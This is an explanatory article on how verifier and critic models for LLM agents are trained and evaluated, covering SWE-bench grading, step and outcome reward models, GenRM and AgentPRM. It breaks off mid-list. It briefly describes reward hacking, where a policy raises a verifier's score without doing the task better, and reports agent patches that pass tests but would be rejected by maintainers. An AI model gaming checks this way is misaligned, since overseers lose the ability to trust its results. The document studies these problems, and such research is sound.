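# Trained critics and generative verifiers for LLM agents: how they are trained and when they help

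## What verifier and critic models are, and how their help is measured

A verifier is a language model that evaluates the work of another language model. It reads an answer, or the record of a longer piece of work, and returns a verdict, usually a number estimating how likely the work is to be right. A critic also writes feedback that the other model can use. Developers want verifiers and critics because language models are inconsistent. A model that fails a task on its first attempt will often succeed on its third, and a reliable verifier could pick out the successful attempt without any improvement to the model itself.

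Training a verifier takes labelled examples and computing time, while a strong general-purpose model can be prompted to judge without that training. Research on verifiers therefore has to establish whether a verifier improves results at all, and whether a trained verifier does better than a prompted general-purpose model.

### An agent at work

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI to its coding evaluations, describes a simple loop in which the model takes one action, sees the output, and takes the next. The model's tools are a command line and a few editors for viewing and changing files.

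A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that the function kernS crashed on the input (2\*x)/(x-1), because the code used a variable named kern before giving it a value. An agent asked to fix this bug might first open the file that contains the function, then run the user's example and get the same crash. It then edits the function so that kern always has a value, runs the example again, gets the right expression, and submits the change. Each action together with its output is a step, so this run has five steps. The full record of reasoning, actions and outputs is the trajectory, and the change to the code is the patch. Real runs are much longer. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a ranking with 88 entries, the leading model used about a million tokens (word fragments) per task.

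The SymPy bug comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the grading. The agent sees the issue and the code but never the tests. The grader then runs two groups of tests on the agent's patch. The first group failed before the original human fix and passed after it. The second passed both before and after, and is run to check that the patch broke nothing else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes both groups. For the SymPy bug, the deciding test calls kernS on the user's expression and checks the result. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 candidate tasks, with three developers per task, and removed 68.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults.

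SWE-bench Verified still had faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious problems in 59.4% of them, such as tests that require a function name the issue never mentions. Several companies' models could also reproduce the original fixes from memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The tests also pass patches that maintainers would reject. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the projects to review 296 patches written by agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged, but even after an adjustment for this inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests.

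The hidden tests are imperfect, and when a study reports that a verifier recognised a "correct" patch, "correct" usually means that the patch passes those tests. Top scores on the benchmark also leave little room for improvement. Vals AI put the best score at 97.0% on 1 September 2026 and no longer runs the benchmark on new models. A perfect verifier could add at most three points to that score.

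### Kinds of judge

On the SymPy run, a verifier might return only a score of 0.9, while a critic might write that the patch stops the crash but that the agent never ran the existing tests. Some authors use the terms loosely and call a model a critic even when it only produces scores.

Judges also differ in what they look at. An outcome verifier reads the finished work and estimates whether it succeeded. A step verifier, also called a process reward model, scores each step. Step verdicts are harder to define than outcome verdicts. Opening the right file is a good step even though it doesn't show whether the patch will work, and a command that fails can be a good step if its error message reveals the cause of the bug. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) point out in *Blind Spots* that an agent's trajectory already contains error messages and test output, so judging it should in principle be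 easier than judging an answer produced in one go.

Verifiers also differ in how they give a verdict. A discriminative verifier computes a score directly, without writing anything. A generative verifier gives its verdict as a word, usually after written reasoning. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) asked the model "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution being checked gave the total as $8 instead of $16. The discriminative verifier scored it 0.999. The generative verifier worked out the total, found the mistake, and scored the solution 0.0015 on average over repeated checks. This example was selected for the paper, so it shows how reasoning can help but not how often it does. Some generative verifiers give a verdict without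 written reasoning. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for coding agents that reads a whole trajectory and answers with a single YES or NO, and they used the relative probability of the two words to compute a score.

All of these are trained models. A prompted judge is a general model given the same question without training for the task. It needs no labels, but *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) says its ratings are often biased or poorly calibrated. The same paper notes that trained verifiers need costly annotation and may not carry over to new domains. Zhang and colleagues found prompted judges weaker than trained verifiers on reasoning tasks, though their judge in the mathematics tests was Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model long out of date.

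A program can also judge an agent's work. A unit test runs the code and reports pass or fail, and the agent's explanation cannot change the result, however eloquent it is. But the test checks only what its author thought to check, and Shum and colleagues observe that it cannot rank two patches that both pass. Recently, verifiers have begun to combine programs and models. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which a fixed program directs six language-model roles that extract the claims made in a finished run, check them, and keep the evidence behind the verdict.

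Work on trained verifiers began in 2021 with school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled them by their final answers alone, and trained a verifier on the labels. When the verifier picked from 100 new solutions, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned one with 175 billion. In 2022 and 2023 researchers turned to step supervision, which labels each line of a solution; Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, cite Lightman and colleagues for the process reward model. Generative verifiers followed in 2024, when Zhang and colleagues used one to raise Gemini 1.0 Pro's score on the school problems from 73% to 93.4%. Verifiers for agents appeared at the end of that year, first in coding projects such as SWE-Gym,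 whose yes-or-no format Shum and colleagues adopted.

### What people use verifiers for

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N selection, in which an agent makes N separate attempts, the verifier scores each finished attempt, and the system submits the one with the highest score. A verifier can also save money by letting the system stop sampling once an attempt scores high enough, or abandon a run whose score has fallen by the halfway point.

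During a run, a verifier or critic can warn or advise the agent, undo a step, or choose the next action from several candidates. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) presents a small trained verifier that ranks alternative actions for a coding agent, and a gate that selects which steps to check. Checking 3.43% of steps raised the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.7 from 75.47% to 77.20%, at 1.09 times the cost. The same judge can work both during a run and after it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports an increase from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, when the method chose each action from nine candidates instead of being given only one. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, choosing among finished attempts added 9.5 points.

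The remaining use is in training by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts many tasks, and each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions from high-reward attempts more likely and those from low-reward attempts less likely. A program can supply the reward if it can check the result; otherwise, a verifier can. The danger is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to raise the verifier's score without doing the task any better.

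In reinforcement learning, "critic" has an older meaning. It is a network that predicts how much reward to expect, but does not write feedback. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the algorithm PPO commonly trains such a network as a second network and compares the actual reward with its prediction.

### Measuring the verdicts

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, 20 right and 80 wrong, and a verifier accepts 18 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, is 8 in 80, or 10%. Its false negative rate, the share of right outputs that it rejects, is 2 in 20, also 10%. Even with these low rates, 8 of the 26 accepted attempts are wrong, almost a third. If a weaker agent got only 5 of 100 attempts right, about two thirds of the attempts accepted by the same verifier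 would be wrong. METR calculates its "false positive rate" among the patches that passed the tests, which are the accepted outputs, so the term's meaning varies between authors.

Unlike both of these rates, AUC doesn't depend on the score at which a verifier accepts an output. It is the chance that the verifier scores a random correct output above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of Shum and colleagues' verifiers reached an AUC of 0.805 on trajectories from the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which means that it scored the correct trajectory above the wrong one in about four out of five pairs. Shum and colleagues computed AUC over a single pool of 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks, which can inflate the result because correct attempts cluster on easy tasks. A verifier that could only tell easy tasks from hard ones would have a respectable AUC but be useless for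 choosing among 32 attempts at the same task.

Calibration error measures how far a verifier's scores are from the fraction of attempts that are actually correct. If a verifier gives 0.9 to a batch of attempts and 60% of them are right, the gap for that batch is 0.3. The calibration error is the average gap over all batches, weighted by their size. Best-of-N selection can work despite a large calibration error because it depends only on the order of the scores, but fixed acceptance thresholds and training rewards need accurate values. In work by Shum and colleagues, two early verifiers improved selection almost equally, by 4.7% and 4.5%, but their AUC differed by 0.095 and one was three times better calibrated. When the verifiers were used as training rewards, the better-calibrated one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

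### Baselines and headroom

The simplest baseline is pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. Choosing at random among several attempts gives the same rate on average, so a verifier helps only if its choices succeed more often.

Majority voting is a tougher comparison where it applies. The system makes many attempts and submits the most common answer, with no judge involved. This works only when matching answers can be counted, as with the final number in a mathematics problem. Two correct patches for the same bug seldom match line for line. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, add that voting can fail when correct answers are diverse or rare. Voting can also be combined with verification. With 100 solutions to choose from, Cobbe and colleagues got their best results by taking a majority vote among the three to five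 that the verifier ranked highest.

At the other end stands oracle pass@N, the success rate if a perfect judge chose among the N attempts. No selector can exceed it, because a perfect judge still needs at least one correct attempt to choose. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) gives the name oracle gap to the distance between this ceiling and a reference output. When the reference is a single attempt, that distance is the headroom, and the natural score for a verifier is the share of it that selection recovers:

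share recovered = (selected − pass@1) / (oracle pass@N − pass@1)

Take an agent that solves 40% of tasks in one attempt. Over eight attempts at each task, at least one succeeds on 80% of tasks, and the verifier's choices succeed on 60%. The share recovered is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 50%. A verifier that chose no better than chance would score zero, and one that preferred wrong answers would score below zero. Published cases look like this:

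| Case | pass@1 | Selected | Oracle pass@N | Gain in points | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, 8 attempts | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 9.4 | 78% |
| Suvarna and colleagues: command-line tasks, 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 as judge | 42.0% | 64.6% | 85.0% | 22.6 | 53% |
| The same attempts, Qwen3.5-9B as judge | 42.0% | 54.2% | 85.0% | 12.2 | 28% |

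The top row has the highest share but the smallest gain because its agent, GPT-5.4 nano, left less headroom to recover. Its 67.0% comes from a separate run, so the share is approximate. Neither column accounts for compute. Eight attempts take roughly eight times as much as one, and the judge adds more.

None of these judges was trained as a verifier. The last two rows use the same attempts, all generated by Qwen3.5-9B. Replacing that small model as judge with the much stronger GLM-5.2 nearly doubled the share recovered. So to show that the training was worthwhile, a study needs to compare the trained verifier with a strong prompted judge on the same attempts, not only with the agent's opinion of its own work.

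## Training a verifier to score answers and steps from labels

A discriminative verifier is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal state into a number. To train one, developers collect a generator's attempts at many problems, label each attempt right or wrong, and adjust the verifier until its scores fit the labels. A program can label a math attempt by comparing its final answer with the known one, or a coding agent's attempt by running the tests that grade the patch.

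### Learning from outcomes

The usual measure of misfit is the binary cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y × log(r) + (1 − y) × log(1 − r)]

Here y is the label, 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the verifier's score between 0 and 1. The loss is −log(r) for a right solution and −log(1 − r) for a wrong one. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the solution is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

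Training minimises the average loss over all the labelled solutions. If the verifier cannot tell a group of solutions apart and 60% of them are right, scoring each one 0.6 gives the lowest average loss for the group, under either cross-entropy or squared error. The verifier therefore learns to output the probability that a solution is right. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error in their main runs on school mathematics and found that cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

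Two other choices mattered more. They trained their generator for only two passes over the data, because after that its solutions became too similar to teach the verifier much. They also trained their verifier to give a score after every token. It learned more slowly than a version that gave a single score at the end, but it performed better in the end, while the single-score version soon began to overfit.

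The labels count a solution as correct if it reaches the right number, even by faulty reasoning. With little training data, the verifier didn't help. Accuracy also began to fall when the verifier chose among more than about 400 solutions, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the work.

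### Step labels from people

Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking the whole attempt "wrong" gives the verifier little to learn from. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label individual steps instead. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The labellers knew the correct final answer to each problem but saw no reference solution. They marked a step positive if it was correct, easy to check and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the data collection, they stopped at the first negative step.

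The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions were chosen because the best verifier at the time scored them highly even though their final answers were wrong. In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

Training on step labels uses the same loss, summed over the steps. The verifier makes its prediction at the last token of each step. Sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives all other tokens a dummy label of −100 so that the training software skips them. Lightman and colleagues' verifier predicts the label as a single token, so it is trained by next-token prediction, but it generates no reasoning.

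The step verifier chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, given 1,860 solutions per problem. An outcome verifier did only slightly better than majority voting. On 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions per question, the step verifier reached 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

But the two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so the labels alone may not explain the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on smaller models, using their large step verifier instead of people to label the solutions. All the small verifiers learned from the same solutions. Those trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every training set size, whether the outcome labels came from the large verifier or from checking final answers. This is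 better evidence for step labels than the first experiment, although the step labels came from a model rather than people.

### Step labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates step labels automatically to avoid paying people to label them. A second model, the completer, takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it several times, and a program checks whether each continuation (or rollout) reaches the right answer. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

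In the earlier example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both, so the right answer is $16. If a solution begins "Together they cost $20" and seven of eight continuations from there reach $16, the soft label is 7/8, or 0.875, and the hard label is 1. Suppose the next step is "20% of $20 is $2", which is false. Of eight continuations from this step, seven subtract $2 and end at $18, but one redoes the sum and gets $16. The soft label drops to 0.125, while the hard label is still 1.

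A rollout label measures whether the completer can reach the correct answer from a given step, so a wrong step counts as good if the completer can recover from it. The opposite error occurs on hard problems, where a correct step gets a 0 because the completer is too weak to finish the solution.

Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own marks on 160 steps from school problems. With four continuations per step and a strong completer, 86% of the labels agreed with their marks. More continuations reduced the agreement, because each one gave a wrong step another chance to reach the right answer by luck. Despite the label errors, the trained verifier did better than the alternatives at choosing among 256 solutions by DeepSeek-67B. It reached 47.0% on 500 MATH problems, against 45.3% for an outcome verifier and 45.4% for majority voting. It also beat a verifier trained on PRM800K.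 Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions coming from a very different generator.

That last result did not hold up well when a team at Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, trained verifiers on rollout labels for solutions to about 500,000 problems. None of the verifiers beat majority voting. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, then compared sources of labels. For each source, the table gives accuracy when the verifier picks one of eight solutions, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, and an F1 score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

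| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1 for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Prompted judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than every row in the table. Training on human labels gave the best results at finding errors, even though the human-labeled data was the smallest set and covered only MATH problems, while the test included harder ones.

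Zhang and colleagues at Qwen improved the rollout labels by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, placed the first error at the same step. This consensus filtering kept about 40% of the data, and a verifier trained on the remaining data matched one trained on all the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels clearly beat soft ones, which had given correct steps low scores because the problem was difficult. The best rule was to label a step wrong only when all eight continuations failed.

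The final 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.5 for finding errors. The much larger judge that had filtered its data scored 61.2 when prompted to do the same task, and GPT-4o scored 61.9, so training beat prompting in this comparison. But o1-mini, a prompted model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9, higher than even Qwen's 72-billion-parameter verifier, which scored 78.3. These models all date from 2024 and early 2025.

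### Why best-of-N can mislead

In the Qwen table, the verifier trained on Qwen's rollout labels picks the best answers but is much worse than the human-trained verifier at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen explain that best-of-N checks only the final answer, while generators often reach right answers by wrong steps, especially on hard problems. A verifier that marks such solutions down therefore scores lower on best-of-N than one that overlooks the wrong steps. On solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error 3.8% of the time, and the one trained on PRM800K found it 38.2% of the time.

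Several published step verifiers had in effect become outcome verifiers. In more than 40% of solutions, their lowest score fell on the final step, where the answer usually is. Qwen's own 72-billion-parameter step verifier was barely better than an outcome verifier of the same size at picking answers (69.3% against 68.9%), though it was twice as good at finding errors.

A developer who only wants the right final number loses little by using a verifier that ignores the steps. But a good best-of-N score is weak evidence that a verifier can tell when to stop an agent partway through a run.

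### Cheaper step labels

Rollouts also cost a lot of computing time. For a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, count 80 generations. Their alternative needs only outcome labels and produces step scores as a by-product. It takes two copies of a language model, freezes one, trains the other, and defines the score of a solution as:

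score = β × log(probability under the trained copy ÷ probability under the frozen copy)

Here β is a fixed constant. Training maps this score to a value between 0 and 1 and applies the cross-entropy loss, which makes right solutions more probable under the trained copy and wrong ones less probable. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its log probability is a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms for a single step gives that step's score. If a step is twice as probable under the trained copy as under the frozen copy, its score is β × log 2.

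Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total up to a step is a kind of average of the final score over all the ways the frozen copy might finish the solution. This average lies between the values that perfectly learned soft and hard rollout labels would give. But the proof holds for any pair of models, trained or not. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the verifier's own outcome score, so if that score is based on the wrong cues, the step scores are too.

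In experiments on MATH, the method beat the paper's own version of Math-Shepherd, which took about 38 times as much computation. Adding rollout labels did not improve the results further. The method did less well in the Qwen comparison, where two verifiers built this way, EurusPRM Stage 1 and Stage 2, scored about 31 for finding errors and came last in best-of-8 selection, at 61.6% and 62.0%.

PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, uses the same scores in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a procedure in which the policy attempts each problem several times, a checker grades the attempts, and PRIME keeps only the problems with both right and wrong attempts. PRIME then trains the implicit verifier on those same attempts, so the verifier keeps up with the changing policy without step labels. The policy update then uses a separate reward for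 each token, as *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) explains. These rewards are easy to obtain, but *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) argues that they need to reflect step quality more faithfully.

A more recent method reads labels off a model's probabilities. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, ask how much a step shifts a model towards the right answer and away from wrong ones:

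step score = shift towards the right answer − average shift towards the wrong answers

Each shift is the logarithm of the answer's probability with the step minus the logarithm of its probability without it. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of every wrong one, the shifts are 0.69 and −0.69, and the step scores 1.39. The four wrong answers are plausible mistakes, mostly sampled from the model. The scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, serve as soft labels in the cross-entropy loss.

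Compared with eight rollouts per step, this cut the time to build the dataset by 84% and the number of generated tokens by 98%. The verifier trained on the new labels was also somewhat better at finding errors, with an F1 of 34.6 against 27.7, though its AUC was only slightly higher (0.765 against 0.759). The method needed the wrong answers, since labels based on the right answer alone gave an AUC of 0.419, which is worse than guessing.

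Both F1 scores are far below the 56.5 that the verifier trained on human labels reached in the Qwen study, although that verifier started from a larger model specialised in mathematics. Lee and colleagues tested only problems with one short known answer. The method would be hard to apply to a coding agent, because a bug can have many correct patches and the model would need a probability for each.

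### Combining step scores

To rank whole solutions, a step verifier must combine its step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps' errors are independent. Multiplying favors shorter solutions, since five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77 and ten give 0.60. Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score instead. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' results, which were 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

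The way step scores are combined matters more with rollout labels, where each score is already a forecast of the final result. Suppose one solution has scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and another has 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The first started from a difficult position and ended almost certain to succeed. But its product is 0.18, against 0.21 for the second, and its minimum is also lower, so both rules select the wrong solution. Using only the last score selects the first solution, which is the right one. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues at Qwen, the last score worked best for verifiers trained on rollouts, while the product or minimum worked best for those trained on labels from people or a judge.

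### When the steps are actions

The distinction between correct and recoverable matters more for agents. An agent fixing the SymPy bug could open the same file three times, and all three actions would be correct, but two would be useless. Some labelling schemes for written reasoning have a separate class for steps that are correct but redundant, such as the "OK" class in *VersaPRM* (2025).

An action can also be wrong and do no harm. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and then undoes the mistake with the back button. Another agent leaves a page to log in before posting a comment, a necessary step that looks like a detour. For actions like these, developers care more about whether the agent can recover than whether the action was correct, so measuring recoverability, the main fault of rollout labels in mathematics, becomes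 something of an advantage.

Programs can supply some step labels. *Beyond Pipelines* describes PRLCoder, which labels lines of code by compiling and testing them, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions step verifiers trained with formal verification tools. Where no such check exists, an action has to be judged by the outcome of the run. This is harder when several different outcomes may be valid, as Yang and colleagues note of complex agent tasks.

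Xi and colleagues train their verifier to predict what they call promise and progress. Promise is the probability that the agent will eventually succeed if it takes this action and then carries on as usual. Progress is the change in promise since the previous step. If the agent has a promise of 0.3 before it opens the login page and 0.5 afterwards, opening the page made progress of 0.2. (An earlier, separate method in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) has the same name, AgentPRM.)

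The training loss adds the squared error in promise to the squared error in progress. Since progress is the difference between two promise scores, the second term needs no extra labels. It penalizes a verifier whose errors differ between neighbouring steps. For example, overrating the first step by 0.2 and underrating the second by 0.2 gives a progress error of 0.4, whereas overrating both by 0.2 gives none.

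To get targets for promise, Xi and colleagues avoid branching off new rollouts at every step. They record 16 complete runs per task and compute the targets from the verifier's own current scores, a technique from reinforcement learning called temporal-difference learning:

1. The verifier scores every step of a run. The last step takes the actual outcome as its target.
2. For each earlier step, the algorithm lists the changes in score from that step to the end of the run, with the actual outcome as the final value.
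3. It adds these changes to the step's current score, multiplying the first by 0.95, the second by 0.95², and so on.
4. The verifier trains on the new targets, and the process repeats with its updated scores.

Suppose the verifier gives the first two steps of a successful three-step run 0.5 and 0.4. Without any further discounting, the first step's target is 0.5 + 0.95 × (0.4 − 0.5) + 0.95² × (1 − 0.4), or about 0.95. If the run had failed, the target would have been about 0.04. If half the runs that start with this step succeed, the verifier learns a promise of about 0.5 for it. The targets stay close to the outcome in short runs, but the verifier's own scores count for more in longer ones. For the first step of a 20-step run, the outcome has only 38% of the weight. Giving the verifier's scores more weight makes the targets depend less on the luck of a single run, but an inaccurate verifier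 will partly learn from its own errors.

AgentPRM needed fewer tokens than rollout labeling and produced slightly better verifiers. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, rollouts used 1.9 times as many tokens, and the success rate for the best of 64 attempts was 72.0% with rollout labels and 74.0% with AgentPRM. On BabyAI, a grid world, rollouts used 2.8 times as many tokens, and the scores were 93.1 with rollout labels and 94.4 with AgentPRM. The test sets had 100 and 90 tasks, so these differences amount to one or two tasks.

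AgentPRM had a much larger lead when it guided the agent's search step by step. On WebShop, with Qwen2.5-3B as the agent and a search that kept eight candidate paths and tried eight actions from each, it reached 76.0%, against 57.0% for an outcome verifier and 54.5% for a step verifier that gave each step its run's final result. On BabyAI, the two step verifiers scored almost the same with this search, at 89.8 and 89.1. Removing the progress term lowered performance on the agent tasks. Xi and colleagues tested agents of at most 8 billion parameters in small simulated environments and did not compare AgentPRM with a strong prompted judge.

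## Training a verifier to write its reasoning before the verdict

The verifiers described so far score a solution or a run without writing anything. But a language model usually solves a mathematics problem better if it works through it in writing first, and checking a solution is a similar task. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained verifiers to write out their reasoning before judging a solution. Their method, GenRM, has a plain version that gives its verdict immediately and a reasoning version that first writes a check of the solution, called a rationale.

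### The verdict as a predicted word

The plain version scores a solution by the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the solution is correct:

score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

The vertical bar means "given". The training loss is −log P("Yes") for a correct solution and −log P("No") for an incorrect one, which is almost the same as the cross-entropy loss of a discriminative verifier. The two also performed about equally well in the experiments, with the plain version sometimes slightly ahead, so turning the score into a word gains little by itself.

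The reasoning version starts from the instruction "Let's verify step by step." It writes a rationale and then answers the same question, so the score now depends on the rationale too:

score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, rationale, question)

Training uses ordinary next-token prediction. The loss is the sum of −log P(token | all preceding tokens) over the rationale and the verdict. The verdict is only one token, so most of the loss comes from the rationale.

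A verifier that still produces text can also keep learning to solve problems. Zhang and colleagues mixed correct solutions into the training data:

total loss = loss on verification data + λ × loss on correct solutions

λ was 1/4 for school mathematics and 1/3 for two simpler algorithmic tasks. Mixing solutions into the training data improved verification on every task, although too many solutions made verification worse. Learning to check solutions also made the model better at solving problems.

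Two rationales for the same solution can reach opposite verdicts. The verifier therefore samples K rationales and averages the results:

score = (1/K) × [P₁("Yes") + P₂("Yes") + … + P_K("Yes")]

Here P₁("Yes") is the probability of "Yes" after the first rationale, and so on. The paper uses K = 32 rationales. If 24 of them lead to a probability near 1 and the other eight to a probability near 0, the score is about 0.75. Averaging repeated runs doesn't help a discriminative verifier, because it gives the same solution the same score every time.

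### Where the rationales come from

Paying people to write thousands of rationales would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had also written the solutions. Asking the model to check each solution and keeping the rationales that end in the right verdict gives poor data, because a guessed verdict is right half the time.

They therefore also showed the model a reference solution to help it find where a faulty solution went wrong. The reference was another model-written solution that reached the correct answer. They discarded rationales with the wrong verdict, and dropped a solution unless more than half of its rationales agreed with the program that had checked its answer. The second filter removes some solutions that the program misgraded and some that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The training examples leave out the reference, so the verifier learns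 to check solutions without one.

Verifiers trained on these rationales did clearly better than verifiers trained on rationales written without a reference. Training on several rationales per solution also worked better than training on one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that using several keeps the verifier from learning the mistakes of any single rationale.

The algorithmic tasks were sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of the words in a list. A program wrote flawless rationales for both tasks, so the results show how well the method can work with perfect training data.

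### The cable problem

The earlier example of two discounted streaming services comes from a longer test problem. In it, Tim cancels a $60 cable package, takes the two services and adds Netflix for $10 a month. The task is to work out how much he saves.

The solution under review ignores the word "each" and uses $8 instead of $16 as the price of the pair. It then adds the price of Netflix to get $18 and concludes that Tim saves $42. The correct total is $26, so he saves $34.

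The discriminative verifier scored this 0.999 and accepted it. The generative verifier marked the first two lines correct, corrected the $8 in the third, carried the correction through to $26 and $34, and answered "No". It wrote its own figures under the heading "Expected Answer" because its training rationales had been written with access to a reference.

Its average score of 0.0015 means that the 32 rationales were practically unanimous, since a single confident "Yes" would have raised the average to about 0.03. The rationales were less unanimous on a harder problem about the equation of a line, where the solution simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2 instead of 3x/2 − 13. The paper prints a rationale that catches the mistake, but the average score was 0.438, so many of the others must have missed it. The discriminative verifier gave this solution 0.827.

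### GenRM's results

GenRM raised the success rate on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among 16 solutions to each problem. On the competition problems in MATH, choosing among 32 solutions raised the rate from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had trained only on school problems. On the algorithmic tasks, which used longer word lists than any in the training data, the rate rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved.

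The verifiers were Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Gemini 1.0 Pro generated the mathematics solutions, and Gemma 2B generated those for the algorithmic tasks. All of these models are long out of date.

The lower figure in each pair is the success rate of a single attempt, so the gains include whatever an ordinary verifier would have added. Results on mathematics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, separate that contribution from the effect of writing out the reasoning. Again, the verifiers had trained only on school problems.

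| Subject | Single attempt | Discriminative verifier | GenRM with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The discriminative verifier alone accounts for 12.1 of the 15.6 points gained in abstract algebra and all but half a point of the gain in elementary mathematics. Written reasoning added more as the questions got harder. On MATH, the verifier that wrote its reasoning needed about five solutions to match the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 result.

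GenRM also beat majority voting on MATH. Its lead over the prompted judge came from what was then a fair test of training against prompting, because the judge was a more capable model than the Gemma verifiers and also wrote 32 rationales per solution.

The comparison with the discriminative verifier is less fair. GenRM generated 32 rationales for each solution, while a discriminative verifier needs only one pass through the model, as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out in comparing the two kinds with equal compute. But on college mathematics, GenRM could outperform the discriminative verifier with a single rationale.

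### ThinkPRM and a check of every step

GenRM keeps a training rationale if its final verdict is right, even if it places the error in the wrong line. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a stricter filter. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, checks each step in writing, marks it correct or incorrect, and then judges the whole solution.

They started from reasoning models, which already write long chains of thought before they answer. The training data came from one of these, QwQ-32B-Preview, in four stages:

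1. The model received a problem and a partial or complete solution from PRM800K, the set of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected.
2. It wrote four checks of the solution, each with a verdict on every step.
3. A program discarded any check with a missing verdict, with a verdict that disagreed with the human label for that step, or with more than 4,096 tokens.
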